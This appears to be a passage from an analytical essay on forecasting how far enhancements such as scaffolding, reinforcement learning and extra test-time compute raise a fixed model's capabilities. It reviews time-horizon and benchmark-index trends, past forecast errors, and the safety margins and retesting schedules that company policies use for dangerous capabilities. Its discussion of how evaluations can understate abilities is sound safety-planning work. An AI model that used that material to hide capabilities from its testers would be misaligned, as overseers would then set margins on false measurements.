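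They offer this as an aid to intuition and expect the limit to vary with the model and the task. They also say such limits are hard to see in published results because researchers tend to move on to enhancements that suit bigger models. Large gains therefore keep appearing even if older models have stopped improving. A chart of the best gains each year could look straight while every model on it was levelling off.

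### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR's March 2024 comparison of GPT-4 versions is one of the few experiments to follow one model through successive rounds of enhancement. It used 195 tasks, including repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering science questions with a browser.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffolding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | Simple | 5% (± 2) |
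| June 2023 update | Simple | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 update | More tools, better prompts and a reward model | 38% (± 6) |

When the agent used the reward model, it proposed eight actions at each step, and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one. OpenAI's post-training had added about as many points as METR's best agent gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two error margins are independent, the true gain could be between zero and about 16 points.

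If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took ten times the compute and added about 25 points, then a gain of 8 points is roughly equivalent to doubling the compute (10^(8/25) ≈ 2). The scaffolding versions represent roughly a year of METR's work, and the trend would have predicted a tenfold gain in that time. Even 16 points would be equivalent to only a little over four times the compute. But METR was a single team, and the trend is supposed to cover everyone's inventions. METR also developed its methods mainly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between the models and so understated the compute equivalent of 8 points.

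The 25 points from OpenAI's post-training are probably a poor guide to what a later round could add. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, but an agent has to follow instructions and issue commands in the right format. A model that can't do this will score close to zero, whatever else it learned in pre-training, and post-training can fix the problem only once. METR also spent just a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model and thought better ones would narrow the gap. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly reports that most of the measured improvement in short reinforcement learning runs came from putting answers in the required format.

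A disappointing second round is also weak evidence about a third. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service and did not try several obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. In its *Resources* summary of the experiment, METR wrote that significantly better results seem likely, especially for someone with the model's weights, as a thief would have. METR also suspected that dangerous tasks had more easy gains left, because OpenAI had probably worked on them less. However, METR chose tasks of a difficulty that suited GPT-4 agents, and for some types of task it first checked that an agent could succeed at all. Both choices exaggerate the differences between agents.

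METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements are hard to get once a model has been competently fine-tuned for this kind of work, though it expected "substantial headroom to remain". Six months later, OpenAI released o1, which used a kind of reasoning training that METR had not tried. Because o1 probably had a different base model, it doesn't show how much METR's version of GPT-4 could have gained.

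Other second rounds have gone better. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that new post-training for OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score from 35 to 48 with most of the pre-training unchanged. In tests of more recent models, the compiler in Zhang and colleagues' experiment roughly tripled GPT-5.2's success at translating theorems, but the 23 experiments on a mathematics competition system brought no reliable gain. These results may differ because the compiler gave the model information it could not have worked out as reliably by itself, whereas most of the competition experiments only changed how the model used its existing abilities. Neither study followed one model long enough to show how fast its gains decline.

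### What reinforcement learning draws out

Interconnects compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team can make the car much faster by improving aerodynamics and other systems, without replacing the chassis or engine. On this view, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the model already has. That would explain why gains can come quickly, and would mean that they end when there is little left to draw out. The rival view is that post-training teaches new skills, in which case the base model sets no such limit.

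Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the two views on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

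so even a small p gives near-certain success after enough attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve in any realistic number of attempts.

They found the opposite in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

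An invented example shows how both can happen. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 problems out of 100 and no chance on the rest. Training raises the chance to 60% on 80 of those 90 problems and lowers it to zero on the remaining ten. The average score on a single attempt rises from 4.5% to 48%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of its 90 problems, while the trained model solves only 80.

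Even if the base model's abilities are a hard limit, that limit can be far above the trained model's current score. Yue and colleagues compared the trained model's score on one attempt with the base model's score on 256 attempts. The gap was more than 40 points for all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. A forecaster can measure this gap on any task that a program can check. If the gap is large, a straight line might be a fair forecast for some time, but gains would have to slow as the single-attempt score approached the limit.

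That limit doesn't apply to every enhancement. In the HumanEval results that Lifland and colleagues collected, GPT-4 solved 84% of the coding problems within 128 separate attempts. With Reflexion and LATS, which let a model learn from its failures, GPT-4 solved 91% and 94%. These scores come from different papers, and GPT-4's ordinary score varied a lot between papers, so part of the difference may come from different baselines. Feedback may still let a model solve problems it would be very unlikely to solve through repeated attempts from scratch.

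### Replies and later experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. It finds that training helps at every value of k when both the reasoning and the answer must be correct. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems that their models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They checked few problems, but their programming results followed the same pattern, and a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by chance. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

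Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, restarting training after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41% over 2,000 more steps, even when correct answers in the wrong format were counted. In a separate test, a small model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training can therefore bring real gains, but a gain alone doesn't show that the model has learned to do something new.

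Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides. They trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training usually raised the score with one attempt and lowered the score with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, which the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved at first, training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in the 1,024-attempt score on a programming benchmark. The effect on the 1,024-attempt score therefore depends on the model, the training data and the task, and a higher score with one attempt doesn't predict it.

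A model can also solve more problems within 1,024 attempts without gaining a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues also looked for new strategies, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

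Smaller experiments with controlled training data test whether reinforcement learning can combine old skills into new ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that it can, if the model already has each skill. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 37% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with only 10% after fine-tuning on examples of combined skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers, and puzzles that required arrangements of the calculation they had not practised.

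*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) is less encouraging. Reinforcement learning did not teach a model to chain two operations it had seen only separately in pre-training, but it could improve the model's chaining once pre-training included a few combined examples. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training carried over to harder versions of familiar programming problems and to combinations of them, but success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. These results are consistent with a model that can build on skills it already has but has difficulty learning entirely new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some outside structure to overcome this limit, because a problem the model never solves provides nothing to reinforce.

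People can supply what is missing in other ways. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding a stage of further training before reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better on hard, unfamiliar tasks than reinforcement learning alone. So others can teach a published model more than it can discover by itself. If combining skills or learning from a teacher matters a great deal, a straight-line trend could last longer than the base model's pass@k suggests, but nobody could calculate in advance when it would end.

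### Reaching a ceiling sooner or raising it

A developer can also put more compute into reinforcement learning on the same model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what this buys in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most were on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They described the success rate R after training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

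R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the next 50,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which made the forecast easier than one for a new kind of task.

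An improved training method may reach the old ceiling with less compute, or it may raise the ceiling. In the invented example below, the original method starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. The faster method needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same score, and the method in the last column has a ceiling of 70%.

| GPU-hours | Original method | Faster method | Higher ceiling |
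|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 52% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 59% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The faster method looks best in a small experiment. As training continues, its advantage shrinks from 12 points to less than one, even though it always saves the same proportion of compute. The benefit of a higher ceiling grows. A forecaster who adds up gains from small experiments may therefore be counting many compute savings that would hardly matter in a long run, though they would still matter to an outsider who could only do a short one.

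Khatri and colleagues found that several common choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly affect speed. Other changes raised the ceiling, including longer answers during training and larger batches of problems. Doing the final layer's calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But this change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined it with their other improvements, so the ceiling gains from separate changes can't always be added together.

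It can be hard to tell whether the model or the training method is causing a plateau. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another 535 steps of the same training changed its scores by less than a point. When they let the model make 512 attempts at each problem, up from 16, its scores rose by 1.3 points in mathematics, 2.2 in programming and 1.8 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They attribute the earlier plateau to too little exploration. The renewed improvement supports this explanation, but it was small, and the experiment was too short to show where the new method would level off.

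Past scores may give little warning of a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of their training runs. Both fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Scores for the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the straight line overestimated them by a growing amount. Forecasts for programming and planning were also less reliable than those for mathematics.

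If training curves generally bend in this way, more compute for an existing method cannot sustain a straight-line trend on one model, so new methods would have to keep raising the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models trained to play chess, pre-training loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A published model's pre-training loss is fixed. If the same relationship holds for other tasks, that loss could help forecast how much a known method will improve the model. It would not help forecast gains from a method that changes the relationship.

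### Spending more than the model was trained to use

Users can also improve a fixed model's results by using more compute on each task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether this keeps working beyond the amounts used in training. For example, if a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on one task during reinforcement learning, allowing it a million might bring no further improvement. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. Other models keep improving past the amount used in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes AI companies began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task.

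To measure it, Tillman sets a threshold N so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. This prevents one unusually long task from changing the result. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier curve would predict. If a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase, the earlier curve would predict 70% at 100 times N. If the model scored 60% there, it would have gained 10 points instead of 20, for a slope of 0.5.

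METR's tests suggest that extra spending on a task now improves results more than it used to. The performance of its 2024 GPT-4 agents levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. In a July note, METR (2026) sees some reason to think that new models tend to make their biggest difference at high levels of spending, where they can reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent. METR adds that if returns don't level off, a score at one fixed level of spending is no longer a satisfactory measure. But newer models may also be better at every budget, and outsiders seldom know how much compute a company used per task in training, so they usually can't tell whether a particular model is extrapolating beyond that amount.

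If a model stops improving at N, a bigger budget brings a limited gain, and further gains require more training or a better method. A model that continues past N could keep improving without any new invention, but only as fast as spending grows. If each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, a steady rise over time requires spending to keep multiplying. Lifland and colleagues set a limit of 100 times the original running cost, which allows just two tenfold increases.

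Tillman expects high ceilings mainly on tasks where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. He also expects better methods for managing long records of work and dividing work among many agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. Some of these methods may be scaffolding that people could add to an already released model. This makes a forecast's starting point uncertain as well as its slope. If testers stop at a small budget, they may later credit new enhancements with abilities the model already had at release.

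## Forecasting performance directly, and allowing for error

Much of the trouble with the enhancement trend comes from converting gains into training compute. Lifland, Becker and Campos came to prefer tracking one model's performance directly, but nobody seems to have done this for long enough to fit a trend line. The performance forecasts that people use follow the newest models instead, and most rely on METR's time horizon or on an index that combines many benchmarks.

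### Time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The forecast is a straight line through the logarithm of h. If the horizon doubles every d days, it will be h × 2^(n/d) after n days.

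Forecasting horizons directly doesn't require estimating how much compute a new method is equivalent to. When reasoning training lengthened horizons, the data captured the gain directly. METR also chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks, so the trend includes gains from better scaffolding too. But anyone who extends the line still relies on the third premise, which here means assuming that later methods will lengthen horizons as fast as earlier ones did.

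Hours look like a steadier unit than multiples of compute, though a tenfold rise in hours does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For these systems, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

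The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

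Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its test suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold at the first rate and nearly 300-fold at the second. Both suites consist mainly of software tasks, so this uncertainty arises within one domain.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A forecaster might use the growth rate from software for a new domain but would need at least one measurement there to set the level. If the new domain's horizon is 30 times shorter than software's and both double every four months, the new domain will trail software by about 20 months. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues for work inside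 OpenAI, the delay will grow and the growth rate from software will be wrong for the new domain.

### Tasks too long to time

By early 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's test suite could measure. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long humans would take on them instead of measuring it. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate is therefore barely precise enough to distinguish this model from one released a year earlier or later.

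METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks thus extended the range of the measurement, and the exponential trend continued. But Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

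If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 20 months. METR would need a year to time a person on a task of that length, and by then the newest models would have horizons ten times longer. It can estimate the human times instead, but the measured horizons would then depend increasingly on guesses.

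It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. In a January note, METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months requires collaboration. Someone on a three-year project gets feedback from a manager along the way, but METR has no tasks in which a model exchanges several messages with a person. It concludes that there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a supervised employee, an unsupervised one, or neither. The trend can be extrapolated that far, but nobody has defined what it would forecast.

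### One score from many benchmarks

An index avoids timing people. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted the following formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α = 3, a model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by 0.55 units would score about 84%, and one that exceeds it by 1.1 units would score about 96%. The benchmark would then be nearly useless for comparing newer models. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, the fit can place an easy benchmark from 2020 and a hard one from 2025 on a common scale, even though researchers had tested only about a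 fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. From this, Ho and colleagues projected a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To make the numbers easier to interpret, they related them to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A score of 4.4 then corresponds to roughly 1,900 hours of work, or nearly a working year. Because the formula is exponential, this estimate is very sensitive to the slope. Over three years, the two ends of the slope's interval give scores that differ by 0.66 units, and therefore horizons that differ by a factor of 11. The same formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 46, which is close to the range that Fithian found unusually easy. Some of the rapid growth in horizons between 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come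 from the measurement scale.

The projection has done well so far. The published index uses different units from the paper, but the gap of about 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index corresponds to 0.84 of the paper's units. On that conversion, the October 2025 trend implied that the best model of June 2026 would be about 9 points above GPT-5, while Claude Fable 5 was about 12 points above it. The same method would have done worse a year earlier, because a line fitted in September 2024 missed the rise that came with reasoning models.

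A new domain can enter the index once enough models have been tested on a benchmark in it. Difficulty estimates are poor at first, because most models score close to zero on a new, hard benchmark. A more basic limitation is that a single number can't show how a model's strengths differ between domains. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, the test of locating photographs, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An enhancement that helped only with coding would raise the index a little and leave a forecaster too pessimistic about coding and too optimistic about locating photographs. How far it raised the index would also depend on how many coding benchmarks people had made. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

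They also tested the index as an alarm for faster progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. If the pace doubled in one period out of ten and the alarm always caught it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones. Only 23% of alarms would be right, so a forecaster who changed the slope at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

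### Why neither line follows a fixed model

Models on the horizon plot and the index get larger over the years, and their developers train them on better data. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They estimate that, with training compute held fixed, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. A rise of 0.3 units a year is equivalent to horizons tripling annually, compared with a 7.6-fold annual increase for the newest models. Over two years, the increases would be about 9-fold and 58-fold.

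Using the trend in new models to forecast an old model's performance could therefore give a figure that is too high by a factor of six after two years. The error may well be larger, because some of the 0.3 units came from improvements that nobody can add to a finished model. It could be smaller for a model that had received little enhancement, or for tasks where tools and scaffolding help more than they do on ordinary benchmarks.

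The index could in principle measure the gain to one fixed model, since researchers can enter each enhanced version as a separate model. The published scores contain one rough example. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning scored 2.22 four months later. If the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, as Epoch AI assumed, the older model gained 0.25 units. At their usual pace, the newest models as a group would have gained about 0.18 units in that time. The older model would then have kept up with them over those four months, but that period is of interest because it contains a major new method. A proper record would also include periods in which little happened.

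### Predicting the effect of a known method

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast a method's effect from a model's general ability. They collected benchmark results for about 100 public models and summarised them in a few dimensions of ability. Once ability has been measured, a forecaster can ignore differences in how efficiently model families turn compute into ability. The forecaster then fits two curves of task score against ability, one with the method and one without. The gap between the curves is the method's effect, and extending both gives a forecast for more capable models. Ruan and colleagues applied this to chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting.

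This handles the fifth premise better than a single compute multiple does, because it allows the effect to change as models improve. But it still needs enough scores from models on which the method has begun to work, as the PaLM results on school mathematics show. Suppose a forecaster had only the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, used size as a stand-in for ability, and extended straight lines through the log-odds of a correct answer. Chain of thought was slightly harmful on the smaller model and multiplied the odds by 4 on the larger one. Extending the lines to the 540-billion-parameter model gives a multiple of about 21 and a score of 82%, but the actual multiple was 6 and the actual score was 56.5%. A forecaster can't tell from two points that a curve is about to flatten, so more models would have helped.

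The approach can forecast how a better model will perform with chain of thought, but it cannot forecast what might replace it, because there is no second curve to fit for a method nobody has invented. It is also less useful for an old model, because the model's general ability before enhancement does not change.

A related approach forecasts general ability from the release date and then forecasts a benchmark score from general ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used it to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the beginning of 2026. The best published score then was about 81%. It is a little surprising that the forecast was too high, because they had warned that it might be too low, since it left out the recent growth in test-time compute.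 The error was small for a forecast made about a year ahead on a benchmark that already had plenty of data.

### How the forecasts turned out

Most other recent forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He made his formal predictions after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025.

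| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

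The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so benchmark scores can barely move for a long time and then rise quickly. Better arithmetic can fix the second mistake but not the first, which was a judgement about whether the process had changed.

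These misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. The forecasts covered the same 18 months, and nearly all of them were wrong because progress sped up, so they are closer to one error than to a dozen independent ones. Other forecasts from about the same time erred the other way. In early 2025, it was reasonable to expect that much larger reinforcement learning runs would soon produce a jump, perhaps to a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 was faster than before, but steady.

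Anyone then forecasting the horizon for November 2026 had to choose how much past data to use. The following forecasts start from GPT-5 and show the result of each choice.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 210 days | 11 hours |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 13 hours |
| 2025 only | 135 days | 26 hours |

The reported figure is about one working week, or 40 hours. Even the steepest of the three lines fell below it, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its estimates at this length are rough. Using more past data improved Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of the costs of other technologies. Here the oldest data reduced accuracy the most, as one would expect if the process itself had changed.

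Cotra had the same difficulty. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case the recent pace was faster. A few weeks later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out at 12 hours. The rise from five hours to 12 was already more than half of the growth, in doublings, that she expected for the whole year.

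Forecasts were furthest off for kinds of tasks that AI had not yet done. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. But he and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now.

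How accurate a forecast seems can also depend on which outcome one checks. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Naam compares the same scenario with the tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI and Google, and finds its horizons more than 100 times too long. Both may be right, because progress on benchmarks and revenue can be close to the scenario's pace while reliability at work is far behind. Someone assessing a dangerous capability would first have to decide whether it is more like benchmark performance and revenue or more like reliability at work.

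### How large a safety margin has to be

A company deciding when to add protective measures doesn't need an exact forecast. It needs an allowance that is large enough until it can test again. If enhancements add r orders of magnitude a year and the next test is t years away, the allowance in training compute is

margin = 10^(r × t)

The slopes that Lifland, Becker and Campos thought defensible, from 0.6 to 1.6, give these margins.

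| Time until the next test | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 years | 63 | 1,000 | 63,000 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of about 3 at six months and 1,000 at three years. The gap is much wider at three years because the same uncertainty about the slope has longer to compound. The informal estimate in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a gain of 3 times a year, would give a six-month margin of 1.7, slightly below the bottom of the range.

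Testers have to convert such a margin back into a score before they can use it, which brings back a milder form of the conversion problem. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 25 points on a test of dangerous skills, as it roughly did for METR's GPT-4 agents, and that a company regards a score of 50% as dangerous. A margin of 2 is then worth 7.5 points, so the company should act when a model scores 42%. A margin of 6.3 is worth 20 points, so it should act at 30%. If ten times the compute added 40 points, that 30% threshold would fall to 18%. The company should therefore use several of its own models to measure how scores rise with compute on the dangerous task itself, rather than borrow the rate from another benchmark.

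The table also assumes that gains arrive smoothly. If they instead come from random discoveries that each bring a tenfold gain and average one a year, six months has a 61% chance of no discovery, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more. The margin of 3.2, which is right for the average slope, would then fail 39% of the time, as would the margin of 6.3. A margin of 10 would fail 9% of the time. A company that expects jumps should choose its margin based on the size of a plausible jump and how often it can accept being wrong, since the average slope helps little with either.

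The margin must also cover errors in the first measurement, such as abilities that testers missed because they used a small budget or a poor scaffold. If good testing would have shown a gain worth a factor of 2, the company needs a margin of 2 × 3.2 = 6.4 to last six months at the middle slope.

### What policies ask for

Published rules mostly let companies choose the size of the margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that miss some of what a model can do, but the code doesn't specify its size. The code normally requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which limits the period the margin has to cover.

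Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a similar interval. It required a new full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancements had accumulated, or once a model had received the equivalent of four times the compute. The first rule uses calendar time, so it does not depend on an estimate of the enhancement trend, but six months of enhancements can improve a model by very different amounts in different years.

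The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when its capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's investigation as showing that it already has, but METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, with a range of uncertainty that extends well to either side.

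A faster pace would also make existing margins expire sooner. If the pace of enhancements doubled, a margin meant for six months would last three. METR's estimate is for Anthropic's newest models, and the pace for a fixed model may not have changed as much. But a company with reason to suspect a change can test more often before it knows how large the change is.

### Testing again, and models that nobody can recall

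Frequent testing replaces part of the forecast with measurement. In the example of random tenfold discoveries, a company that tests every month would face the same discoveries over the year, and its margin would still fail when one arrived. But it would find out within about a month instead of six, and could then restrict access or add safeguards. This works only if the testers use the new methods, because running last year's scaffold again would mostly confirm last year's result.

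METR says that one time-horizon evaluation, with around 1,000 runs, typically takes at least one to two weeks. Repeating it monthly would take up to half of a team's time for a single model, and tests of laboratory skills would take longer. A company could instead run a small set of automatic tests every few weeks, and do the full assessment only when those scores change or an important new method appears.

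Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access in response to further tests, though the results may help others prepare. The margin at release therefore has to last for as long as people might use the copies. That period has no fixed end, so the relevant row of the table is three years or more, where the estimates run from 63 to 63,000. Gains to one model probably run out well before the top of that range, but nobody knows where. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses the same control over access without having had the chance to choose a margin.

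A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can delay. If it keeps them private for a year and tests the model with each important new method, it will have measured a year of gains on the tasks it cares about. That record would not rule out a later discovery, but it could show that the gains were levelling off or that they were coming faster than the developer had assumed. The developer would give up a year of the benefits it expected from publishing.
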